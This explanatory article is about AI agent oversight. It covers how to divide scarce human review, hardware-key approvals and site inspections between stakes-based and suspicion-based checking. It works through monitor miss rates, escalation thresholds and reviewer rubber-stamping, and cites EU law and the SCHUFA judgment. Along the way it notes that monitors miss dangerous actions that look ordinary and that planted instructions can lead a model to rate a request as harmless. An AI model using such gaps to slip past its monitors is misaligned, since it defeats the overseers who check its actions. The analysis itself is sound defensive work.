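# Reserving costly physical-world checks for high-stakes decisions in AI oversight

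## What cheap and costly checks can each do

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files, sending messages or making payments. Some of these actions do harm, perhaps because the agent misread a request or opened a web page where an attacker had planted false instructions. Oversight means finding harmful actions and stopping or undoing them. Software can examine every action at almost no cost, but people, security devices and site visits are scarce, so whoever runs an agent has to choose which actions to check with them.

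An agent might perform 10,000 actions a day while its reviewer can read only about 100 of them properly. That 100 is her reviewer capacity, the number of cases she can examine before her accuracy falls. These numbers are invented, but real ones look similar. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off area with limited access to files and no network, and 720 had to go outside it. Under manual approval, each of the 720 would have interrupted the user. Still, 74% of the 86 deployed agent systems that Pan and colleagues studied relied mainly on human evaluation, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

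### Kinds of check

A cheap check is an automated test that can run on every action. It may be a fixed rule or a monitor, which is a program or model that scores how dangerous another system's actions are. A costly check, such as human review, a hardware-backed approval or a site inspection, is limited by the availability of people or devices, or by travel. A physical-world check is a costly check that needs a person, a device or a place and that software alone cannot carry out. Hardware-backed approval fits this definition because a model cannot touch a physical security key, but human review is a borderline case because a language model can read the same log as a person.

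Checks also differ in when they happen. A gate is a check that must pass before an action takes effect, while an audit happens afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, Codex runs behind a gate that lets everyday low-risk actions go ahead and stops higher-risk ones for review. Reading yesterday's log would be an audit. The difference matters most when an action can't be reversed. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a checkpoint after an irreversible deployment "can only document the result".

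Gates delay the agent, though, because it has to wait for the reviewer. If it carries on with other work in the meantime, later steps may already depend on the action by the time the reviewer rejects it. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends passing unanswered requests to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. An audit causes no delay, and it may be enough for mistakes that are easy to reverse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's coding agent can edit files inside a project without prior review because the user can inspect the edits later through version control.

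| Check | Cost | Delay | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Almost nothing | Negligible | An action broke an exact limit | Any danger that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Monitoring model | One or more model calls | Usually seconds | An action looks dangerous in context | Whether the score is right |
| Human review | A trained person's attention | Minutes to hours, with a queue | A person with authority accepted the action | Whether she understood it |
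| Hardware approval | A registered device and its holder | Until the holder responds | Someone was present and consented | Whether the consent was well informed |
| Site inspection | Days of an inspector's time | Days or more, if there is access | What is physically in a place | What is in places nobody declared |

Jarmak would use a rule for questions with exact answers, such as whether an agent wrote outside its allowed directory, because a model adds variance there without adding judgment. A model becomes useful when the answer depends on context, such as whether a plan for moving a database includes a credible way to reverse the move. Some dangers show up only across a sequence, where the agent had permission for every step but the steps together bypassed a control. For those, Jarmak proposes a reviewing agent that can examine the whole record, with a person keeping the final verdict.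 This division of labour is one practitioner's design convention, and Jarmak says no independent measurement supports it.

Hardware approval is a narrower check. A security key is a small device that signs messages with a secret it holds. Under W3C's *Web Authentication*, the web standard for such keys, the signed reply to a request proves that the user who registered the key was present and consented. How much it proves about that user depends on the settings. Cappalli (2025), discussing the standard, separated user presence from user verification, which requires a fingerprint, a PIN or a similar gesture. A touch alone therefore shows that somebody was at the key, but not who. Most people use a key to log in, after which an agent acting with their permissions can do hundreds of things in the same session. Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 ships hardware-backed authorization for AI agent workflows*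 describes a newer use, in which a touch approves one specific action, such as a change to a database's structure. A device can also provide an attestation, which is a signed statement about its identity and the software it is running.

Site inspection is the slowest of the five checks, and nuclear verification has the longest record of using it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. In 2023 its inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days on more than 3,000 field activities, an average of between four and five days each, according to NEI Magazine. The agency does much of its routine monitoring remotely. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, alongside nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 2,800 satellite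 images.

Without visits, inspectors can lose track of nuclear material. After almost a year without access to the Iranian sites hit by military attacks in June 2025, the IAEA (2026) told its board that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material there. According to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the declared material it had been unable to verify, including 440 kg of high-enriched uranium. Even with access, inspections can leave questions open. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states remained in peaceful activities. For another 61 states, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether there was undeclared material.

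### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Any of these checks can make two kinds of error. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that it flags. These are percentages of different groups, and most of the arithmetic below follows from harmless actions far outnumbering dangerous ones.

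Escalation means passing a case from a cheaper check to a costlier one, and the escalation threshold is the level of risk, score or stakes above which this happens. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and how many it adds for each miss avoided depends on the cases. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) used rules and a language model to score 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard, from 0 to 100. Catching every dangerous action required a threshold so low that nearly every harmless action also went to a person. The trade-off would be less severe in ordinary traffic, where a smaller share of actions are hard.

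Calculating either rate also requires someone to decide which actions are dangerous. Turan had three language-model personas, standing in for human reviewers with different attitudes to risk, label the same 125 actions. Their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), so a published miss rate depends on whose labels were used.

### One day of the agent's work

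Suppose ten of the day's 10,000 actions are dangerous. The monitor flags nine of them, a miss rate of 10%. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless actions, which adds about 100 false alarms. So about 109 cases reach the reviewer, slightly more than she can read properly, and nine of them, or 8%, are dangerous. If she stops half of the dangerous cases she sees, she stops 4.5 on an average day. The other 5.5 go ahead, one because the monitor missed it and 4.5 because she approved them.

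The figure of one half is an assumption, and it may be too high because reviewers tire. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid participants stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, and fewer late in a session.

The general rule is short. The reviewer can stop a dangerous action only if the monitor has escalated it. Write $e$ for the share of dangerous actions that the monitor escalates, and $r$ for the share of those that the reviewer then stops. Out of $D$ dangerous actions, $eD$ reach her and she stops $r$ of these, so the share stopped overall is

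$$s = e \times r$$

Here $s = 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Since $r$ cannot exceed 1, $s$ cannot exceed $e$. A perfect reviewer would stop nine of the ten actions, but the tenth would still go ahead because she cannot catch what the monitor misses. With these numbers, the reviewer is the weaker check. Making her perfect would stop 4.5 more actions a day, while making the monitor perfect would stop only 0.5 more. If the monitor had flagged only three of the ten, even a perfect reviewer would have stopped just three.

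Medicine has long used the same arithmetic. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* (Gass, 2020) explains how health programmes give everyone a cheap test and reserve a more expensive laboratory test for those who test positive. If the first test finds 95% of infections and the second finds 80%, together they find 76%, which is fewer than either finds alone. In exchange, false alarms fall from 15% of uninfected people after the cheap test to 0.15% after both.

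Anthropic measured a similar tradeoff in the automated gate for its coding agent. A fast filter checks each action that the fixed rules have not already allowed, and a slower reasoning step re-examines whatever the filter flags. Adding the slower step cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. The slower step must therefore have kept flagging about 89% of the dangerous actions that reached it (0.83 divided by 0.934). The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real dangerous actions.

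The value of $r$ in the formula has to come from cases that the monitor escalated. Gass's 76% uses each test's stand-alone rate, which is correct only if the tests err independently, and often they don't. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the usual pattern when two tests tend to agree, which is that the later test does better among cases the earlier one flagged and worse among those it passed. A reviewer who spots the same blatant dangers as the monitor will do well on the cases it escalates but would be little help with the dangerous actions it misses. Running the same monitor twice adds little for the same reason. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* recommends following a positive result with a different kind of test where one exists.

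### Why most alarms are false

It may seem odd that a monitor which catches 90% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones should be wrong eleven times out of twelve. The reason is that the 90% applies to ten actions and the 1% applies to 9,990. If $p$ is the share of all actions that are dangerous and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, then Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a flagged action is dangerous:

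$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{e\,p}{e\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

If one action in a thousand is dangerous ($p = 0.001$), only 8% of the actions the monitor flags are dangerous. Catching every dangerous action would raise that share only to 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%.

The same problem arises in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small site with one security officer, two intrusions a day and 1,000,000 log records a day. If each event takes up ten records, the site has 100,000 events a day. A detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless events then raises 100 false alarms a day, and even if it catches both intrusions, only 2% of its alarms are real. For two-thirds to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 100,000. Axelsson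 concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limited such systems, because an officer who gets that many will stop responding.

Even when only 8% of the actions in a reviewer's queue are dangerous, that share is far higher than in the traffic as a whole. If she read 100 random actions a day, she would find a dangerous one about every ten days, whereas the monitor's queue contains nine a day. But she cannot learn about the tenth dangerous action from her queue, because it is among the roughly 9,890 unflagged actions. Jarmak proposes that people also sample unflagged cases to estimate how much the monitor misses.

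The example also counts all ten dangerous actions alike, though their stakes may differ enormously. Stakes here means the size of the loss if the decision is wrong, including whether anyone can undo it. Stopping 4.5 of the ten is a tolerable result if the others only overwrite scratch files, but a poor one if they include deleting a production database.

### Where the costly checks could go

Designers of oversight disagree about how to use the reviewer's hundred readings and the even scarcer key taps and site visits. Checking by stakes reserves them for the most serious decisions. AWS, for example, asks for explicit human approval of every high-risk or irreversible action. Checking by suspicion sends people the actions that a monitor scores as most dangerous, as in the example above. A random audit picks cases by chance, whatever their score or stakes, so every action has some chance of being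 examined. Kaul, of IBM, writing with the key manufacturer Yubico, favours making high-value actions, such as large payments, wait until an authorised person taps a physical key. OpenAI and Anthropic have handed most approvals of their coding agents' actions to automated reviewers, though Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

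## The case for checking by stakes

Checking by stakes means considering first how bad a mistake would be, and only then, if at all, how likely it is. An agent might be wrong one time in a thousand both when renaming a scratch file and when deleting a customer database, but only the second mistake could ruin a company. On this view, the reviewer with 100 readings a day should use them on deletions, payments and messages to outsiders, and leave the rest of the 10,000 actions to software.

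### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano draws the distinction behind this view most clearly in *low stakes alignment*, an essay on training AI systems to do what people want. He calls a situation low-stakes if people "care very little about any small number of decisions" and mind only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If a customer-service model starts giving clumsy answers after a product changes, its operator can collect better answers and retrain it, and the clumsy answers do little harm in the meantime. In a high-stakes setting, one decision can do damage that retraining cannot repair.

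Christiano also gives a formal version. Let $\rho$ be the most that a single decision can change the outcome, and let $k$ be the number of decisions that pass before retraining catches up. Over $T$ decisions, the goal is to lose no more than roughly

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

compared with a system that always acted well. Because the total grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per decision shrinks as the system keeps working. Suppose one decision can cost at most \$10 and retraining lags by 100 decisions. Leaving out a constant factor, the formula allows a total loss of \$1 million over a million decisions, or \$1 each, and after 100 million decisions the average falls to 10 cents. If one decision can cost \$1 million, the same formula allows an average loss of \$100,000 over the first million decisions, which is no comfort to anybody. Christiano accordingly treats the bound as meaningful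 only when $\rho k$, the damage possible before retraining, is small beside everything at stake. The mathematics is also firmer for simple models than for neural networks, where Christiano expects a similar result but cannot prove one.

Christiano distinguished low-stakes from high-stakes settings to divide up a research problem, but the distinction also bears fairly directly on how people should review decisions. In a low-stakes setting, people can review a sample of decisions afterward, because they only need to supply enough corrections for the next round of training. In a high-stakes setting, a correction would come too late, so a decision has to pass the check before it takes effect.

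A setting counts as low-stakes only if AI systems cannot corrupt their own training or seize control of resources faster than people can retrain them. Such a setting can still be unsafe. Christiano argues that even a world with so many safeguards that nothing big can change quickly could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that humans do not understand. A reviewer who saw only the large decisions would miss that kind of harm.

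### When a review pays for itself

How large does a loss have to be before a review is worth its cost? Suppose an action has probability $p$ of being a harmful error, and the error would cost $L$. A review costs $c$ and catches the error with probability $d$. Without a review, the average loss is $pL$. With one, the operator pays $c$ every time and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the average cost is $c + (1-d)pL$. The review is worthwhile when

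$$c + (1-d)\,pL < pL, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{dL}$$

If a review costs \$20 and catches half of errors, reviewing an action that could lose \$100 is worthwhile only if the action is more than 40% likely to be wrong. For a possible loss of \$1 million, the threshold drops to 0.004%, or one chance in 25,000. If the possible loss is below \$40, a review costs more than it saves on average, even when the action is certain to be wrong.

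The table gives the threshold for a \$20 review at three levels of reviewer accuracy. The lowest accuracy, 13.6%, is the share of planted dangerous commands that participants in Anthropic's test stopped.

| Loss if the action is wrong | Reviewer catches every error | Reviewer catches half | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$100 | 20% | 40% | Never worth reviewing |
| \$10,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
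| \$1 million | 0.002% | 0.004% | 0.015% |

Replacing a perfect reviewer with a poor one raises the threshold about sevenfold, while reducing the loss from \$1 million to \$100 raises it 10,000-fold. Checking by stakes is attractive in large part because losses vary so widely that even a crude guess at them separates most of the actions worth reviewing from the rest.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the first column of this table for a language model deciding whether to act on its prediction or hand the decision to a person. With a labour cost $c$ and an error cost $L$, the model should escalate whenever its confidence falls below $1 - c/L$. The proof assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated, so that predictions it rates at 90% are right 90% of the time. If the model is consistently overconfident or underconfident, the average cost rises with the size of the bias.

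Calibration is hard to establish where the stakes are highest. To be 95% confident that a kind of action goes wrong less than once in 25,000 times (0.004%), an operator would need a record of about 75,000 such actions without an error. Few operators will have that record for a high-stakes action such as deleting a production database. In practice, a threshold of 0.004% therefore means reviewing every action in the class.

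The formula also assumes that the reviewer only removes errors and never adds any. That is reasonable if all she can do is veto, and if a wrongful veto costs little. It fails if she takes the decision over. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior agent that can pass its task to a senior one, which gets it right with probability $q$. If passing the task on costs $\gamma$, then at the last step the junior should do so when its belief in its own success is below

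$$q - \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

As $L$ grows, this threshold rises towards $q$ but never exceeds it. A junior that is justifiably 97% sure should keep the task if the senior is right only 95% of the time, however much is at stake. High stakes are a reason to consult someone more reliable, which a person may not always be.

The right value for $c$ also depends on reviewer capacity. The \$20 wage is correct only if the operator can hire another reviewer whenever the losses she would prevent exceed her wage. If the agent makes 500 changes a day, each with \$1 million at stake, and the only reviewer can read 100, the cost of reading one change is the loss she could have prevented by reading another. She should then read the 100 with the highest $d \times p \times L$ and skip the rest, even if they are all above the 0.004% threshold.

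That product includes $p$, so the formula only partly supports checking by stakes. Suppose an action could lose \$1 million but has a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong. Reviewing it costs \$20 and prevents \$5 of loss on average. Reviewing an action that could lose only \$100 but has a 50% chance of being wrong prevents \$25 on average. Someone who ranked by stakes alone would review the first action and be worse off.

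There are two decent replies. The first is that averages are the wrong measure for a loss the operator would not survive. Ten thousand losses of \$100 add up to the same as one loss of \$1 million, but a small firm can absorb the small losses over several years and might go bankrupt the day it suffers the large one. The second is that stakes are easier to judge from an action than the chance of error is. Anyone can see from a command that it deletes a table, but the chance that the deletion is a mistake has to be estimated, and an attacker may be able to influence that estimate. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises against letting a language model rate a request's risk if the model reads the same untrusted content as the request, since that content could lead it to mark the request as harmless. AWS would have fixed rules assign the rating and treat a model's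 rating as an optional addition that the rules re-check.

### Grading actions in advance

Operators rarely know $L$ in dollars, so they grade actions by type. In AWS's scheme, low-risk, reversible actions run without review. Medium-risk actions also run, but an operator gets a notification. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. The operator writes these tiers as policies at the gateway that the agent's commands pass through, so they apply before the agent can act.

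AWS's security guidance proposes a different baseline, in which an agent may read data freely, one reviewer should approve even low-risk changes, and payments, data deletion and external messages need something stricter, such as several reviewers or approval through a separate channel. A small, reversible edit that could run freely under the other page might therefore have to wait for a person under this guidance. That difference decides whether human review is feasible for a coding agent that makes thousands of small edits a day.

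Most such schemes give special weight to reversibility, and the formula shows why. Suppose a deletion would cost \$1 million, but a backup allows the operator to restore the data for \$500. With the loss reduced to \$500, a \$20 review that catches half of errors is worthwhile only if the chance of error exceeds 8%, up from 0.004% without the backup. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on models that write, defend and test software, calls reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". But the saving depends on somebody noticing the deletion before the backup expires, so making actions reversible moves some of the checking from gates to audits.

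*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also grades actions on the severity of the harm, whether an independent test can confirm that the action was right, whether an adversary can shape the information the agent relies on, and the time available for review. If an action has to happen within ten seconds and a competent person needs five minutes to review it, nobody can approve it individually, however serious it is. The operator then has to choose between letting the agent act without that approval and not automating the action.

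Reach matters separately from reversibility, though the two often go together. An email to a customer is hard to take back partly because it has left the organisation. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students using a general-purpose agent and found that their desire for control did not simply rise with the stakes. The task the researchers framed as highest-stakes scored like the low-stakes tasks. Students withdrew trust and wanted to confirm the agent's action in a different task, whose result was harder to undo and visible to other people. The two tasks differed in several ways at once, so the study does not show whether irreversibility or visibility made the difference. It does suggest that if a system decides when to ask for confirmation from objective stakes alone, it will sometimes interrupt users when they see no need and fail to ask when they would have liked it to.

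*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks whatever is on a forbidden list, then lets through whatever is on a safe list, and sends the rest to a person. Each action is graded for reversibility and for impact. If the grades are coarse, the gate holds up many safe actions and users start approving by reflex, but very fine grades take a lot of work to keep up to date. AWS suggests reducing the number of approval requests by letting a reviewer approve a narrow pattern once, such as a specific command on a specific resource, while excluding riskier operations or requiring the reviewer to reconfirm them at intervals. A broader grant that covers every future operation of a type would remove human oversight from that whole type.

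Designers also differ on how to combine stakes with the chance of error. The $c/(dL)$ rule multiplies them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) joins them with "or", so an agent should stop and ask if its chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds its spending limit. The second rule is simpler to write and audit, but it requires the agent to ask a person before sending even a trivial email, because sending an email is irreversible.

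None of these schemes specifies whose loss to count. Suppose wrongly refusing a loan costs the bank \$200 in profit and the applicant \$5,000. Counting only its own loss, the bank would pay for the \$20 review when the chance of error exceeded 20%, but the threshold should fall to about 0.8% if the applicant's loss is counted too. Left to itself, a bank would therefore review far too few refusals, which is one reason for legislators to intervene.

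### Decisions reserved for a person

Some rules require a person to make a decision regardless of how likely an error is. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes that a person should confirm every irreversible action by an AI agent, even one that appears to comply with all the agent's rules. European law contains similar duties for certain decisions about people, although fewer apply today than one might think.

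*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, override that output and stop the system safely. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the article doesn't require anyone to approve each decision.

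Remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage, is the exception. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule exists because an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned, according to the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. If each reviewer caught half of the false matches, and they erred independently, the pair would catch three-quarters. Two people who talked each other into a match would do worse, so it matters that they verify it separately. The rule also has a large gap, because it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in those settings can end in an arrest.

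As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set its start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Systems on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their designs later change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

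The older duty is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies and which the July regulation did not amend. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The European Union has debated weakening Article 22, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that by spring 2026 the proposal had disappeared from a draft compromise among member states.

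In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what counts as a decision based "solely" on automated processing. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

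On that account, the lender made a human decision, or at least a separate one. The Court looked at how lenders used the score. A low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judgment, so producing the score was itself an automated decision whenever a lender drew strongly on it. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the article therefore protects people whether or not they invoke it. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that much of this depends on a factual finding about lenders' habits. A lender that often departed from the score would be in a different position, but the Court set no percentage for how often that must happen.

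The broadest categorical statement of 2026 concerns military force. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, as covering the launch of any major military operation. Choosing a single target might fall under the first description but not the second. China's account of the leaders' earlier talks in September also referred to human control (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the November understanding will work. It is a political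 understanding with no published procedure, and "involved" could mean anything from authorising a strike to only watching it.

### Answering for a decision

A supporter of the $c/(dL)$ rule may find these duties wasteful, and may object to paying a loan officer if a scoring model errs less often. The usual reasons for paying the officer have little to do with error rates.

One of them is accountability, which means that someone must be able to explain a decision and take responsibility for it. OQ's case shows how this can break down when software sits between two organisations. She could not get a full explanation from either company, because SCHUFA kept the details of the score secret and said that the decision was the lender's, while the lender, as the German court that referred the case observed, didn't have those details. Naming a responsible person with access to the reasons would have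 helped her in a way that a more accurate score would not. AWS's advice to log who approved each action, and when, serves the same purpose inside a company.

The other answer is the right to contest. An applicant may know that a debt on her record belongs to someone with the same name. If she can reach a person with the power to change the outcome, that person can correct an error the model had no way to find. Appeals also help direct checks to the decisions most in need of them, because people who ask for a review often have some reason to think the decision is wrong. However, this only works if they learn of the decision in time and the decision-maker can still reverse it. Both conditions usually hold for a loan refusal and neither holds for a military strike, which is a good reason to require a person's approval before a strike but only a right of appeal for a loan.

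### Review in name only

An organisation can seem to comply with any of these duties by having a person approve whatever appears on a screen. In the formula, $d$ then falls towards zero while $c$ stays the same, so the review is no longer worth doing at any level of stakes.

This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose that 600 of the agent's 10,000 daily actions are irreversible, and the operator requires human approval for each. A reviewer who can read 100 actions properly in an eight-hour day spends nearly five minutes on each. To review all 600, she would have 48 seconds for each. AWS warns that sending every action to people produces "rubber-stamp approvals", and requiring approval for a broad category of actions has much the same effect on a smaller scale. Experiments with reviewers have begun to measure how far accuracy falls.

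Article 14 of the AI Act addresses part of the problem by requiring providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. But awareness of a bias does not necessarily remove it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* cautions that oversight is not a complete solution, because it depends on a person with enough training to notice a problem and enough authority to act on it. A junior clerk who must justify every departure from the score, but never has to justify accepting it, has formal authority but little real freedom to use it.

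AWS asks operators to show reviewers the agent's reasoning, data sources and the possible consequences of its proposed action, because a reviewer who sees only the action has little to judge it by. It also recommends checking approval records for signs of fatigue and adjusting the tiers accordingly.

The SCHUFA judgment offers a tougher test, since the Court considered how lenders used the score in practice, not just who formally made the decision. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to any human reviewer by asking how often she departs from the system's recommendations. But a reviewer who approves 999 recommendations out of 1,000 may not be reading them, or she may be reading every one from a system that is wrong once in a thousand times. To tell the difference, someone would have to know which recommendations were wrong and check whether she rejected them.

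## The case for checking by suspicion

If an agent proposes 500 database changes in a day, all with the same amount at stake, a reviewer with time for 100 cannot choose by stakes. She needs some sign of which changes are likely to be wrong. Checking by suspicion gives her the actions that look most dangerous based on the monitor's evidence, because reviewing a harmless action prevents no loss.

Suppose the agent that performs 10,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous, now has a reviewer with time to check only 50. The monitor scores every action, and the operator sorts the scores into three bands. The numbers are again invented.

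| Score band | Actions | Dangerous actions | Chance that an action is dangerous | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,800 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Middle | 180 | 4 | 2.2% | 23 |
| High | 20 | 5 | 25% | 333 |

### The likelihood ratio

The last column compares how often a score turns up among dangerous actions with how often it turns up among harmless ones. For any piece of evidence $x$,

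$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(x \mid \text{harmless})}$$

Half of the dangerous actions score high, but only 15 of the 9,990 harmless ones do, or 0.15%. A high score is therefore about 333 times as likely for a dangerous action as for a harmless one (50% divided by 0.15%). A ratio of 1 would mean that the score gave no information, and a ratio below 1 would be evidence that the action is harmless.

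Bayes' theorem turns the ratio into a probability. Before anyone looks at the score, the odds that an action is dangerous are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 333 gives odds of 1 to 3, which is the 25% in the table.

Ratios also multiply across independent pieces of evidence, so weak signs can add up. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each 1.5 times as common in dangerous work as in harmless work. One such step raises the chance of danger only from 0.1% to 0.15%, but all ten have a combined ratio of 58, which raises the chance to about 5%. In real work the steps are rarely independent, and ten similar file reads may be little more evidence than one. Still, the combined effect is a good reason to score an agent's whole trajectory, meaning its full sequence of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that watching single actions was no longer enough once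 a model could work alone for hours or days. The company added a monitor that reads the trajectory as it develops and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.

### Why the highest ratios come first

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that flagging every case where this ratio exceeds a cutoff $k$ gives the lowest miss rate of any test with the same evidence and false-alarm rate. This result is now known as the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The cutoff is set to give the allowed false-alarm rate, and if many cases fall exactly at the cutoff, some of them are flagged at random to reach that rate.

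For a given number of false alarms, an operator catches the most dangerous actions by first reviewing the cases with the highest ratio of dangerous to harmless actions. Suppose an operator reviews the middle band and skips the high one. She could drop enough middle-band cases to remove 15 harmless actions from the queue, then add the whole high band, which also contains 15 harmless actions. The number of false alarms would stay the same, but the added cases contain five dangerous actions, while the dropped cases contained about 0.34 on average. A similar swap would improve any plan that reviews cases with a lower ratio while skipping cases with a higher one.

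The general proof takes only a few lines. Write $f_1(x)$ and $f_0(x)$ for the probability of evidence $x$ among dangerous and harmless actions. Let $a(x)$ be 1 where the ratio rule flags a case and 0 where it does not, and let $b(x)$ do the same for any rival rule. The ratio rule flags a case when $f_1(x)$ is greater than $k f_0(x)$, so wherever the two rules disagree, both brackets below have the same sign:

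$$\sum_x \bigl(a(x) - b(x)\bigr)\bigl(f_1(x) - k f_0(x)\bigr) \ge 0$$

Multiplying this out shows that the ratio rule's lead over a rival rule in dangerous actions caught is at least $k$ times its lead in false alarms. A rival rule with the same false-alarm rate therefore cannot catch more dangerous actions.

A reviewer is limited by the total number of cases she can read, not by false alarms, but she should still start with the highest ratio and work down until her time runs out. An action's chance of being dangerous always rises with its ratio. Replacing a middle-band case with a high-band one takes the same amount of reading and covers 0.23 more dangerous actions on average.

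For this argument to hold, the monitor's scores only have to put the cases in the right order. A monitor that gives a score of 90 out of 100 to actions with a 25% chance of being dangerous is badly calibrated, but it can still rank cases perfectly.

The lemma compares rules that use the same evidence, so it cannot improve that evidence. A dangerous action that looks ordinary will have a low ratio under all of these rules. The lemma also assumes that the operator knows how dangerous actions tend to look. If she estimated the ratios from last year's accidents, they may rank this year's actions badly.

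### Adding unequal stakes

So far every dangerous action has counted the same. When losses differ, the quantity to rank by is the expected loss averted, $dpL$, which is the reviewer's catch rate times the chance of error times the possible loss. Cases also take different amounts of time to read, so if a review takes $t$ minutes, the reviewer should rank by

$$\frac{d\,p\,L}{t}$$

Here are three cases for a reviewer who catches half of the errors she sees.

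| Action | Chance of error | Possible loss | Reading time | Loss averted per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to a customer | 90% | \$500 | 2 minutes | \$112.50 |
| Price change | 40% | \$1,000 | 5 minutes | \$40 |
| Database migration | 2% | \$100,000 | 20 minutes | \$50 |

The refund should be checked first, even though it has the least money at stake, because it is probably wrong and takes two minutes to read. The migration belongs in the middle, although ranking by stakes alone would put it first and ranking by suspicion alone would put it last.

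Calibration matters once money enters the ranking. If the migration's real chance of error were 0.2% instead of 2%, reading it would avert only \$5 in expected losses per minute, and it should drop to last place. A monitor that exaggerated every risk tenfold would still give the right order if stakes were equal, but when they differ, exaggerating the risk of just one type of action is enough to send the reviewer to the wrong cases. This is a practical reason to keep stakes in the ranking but estimate them separately from risk, with rules where possible, so that one bad estimate doesn't corrupt both.

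### Two thresholds and a stronger monitor

With equal stakes again, the reviewer of the 10,000 actions should read all 20 high-band cases first. They contain five dangerous actions. She has 30 readings left and 180 middle-band cases, which the first monitor cannot tell apart. If she picks 30 at random, she can expect to find

$$30 \times \frac{4}{180} \approx 0.67$$

more, for a total of about 5.7.

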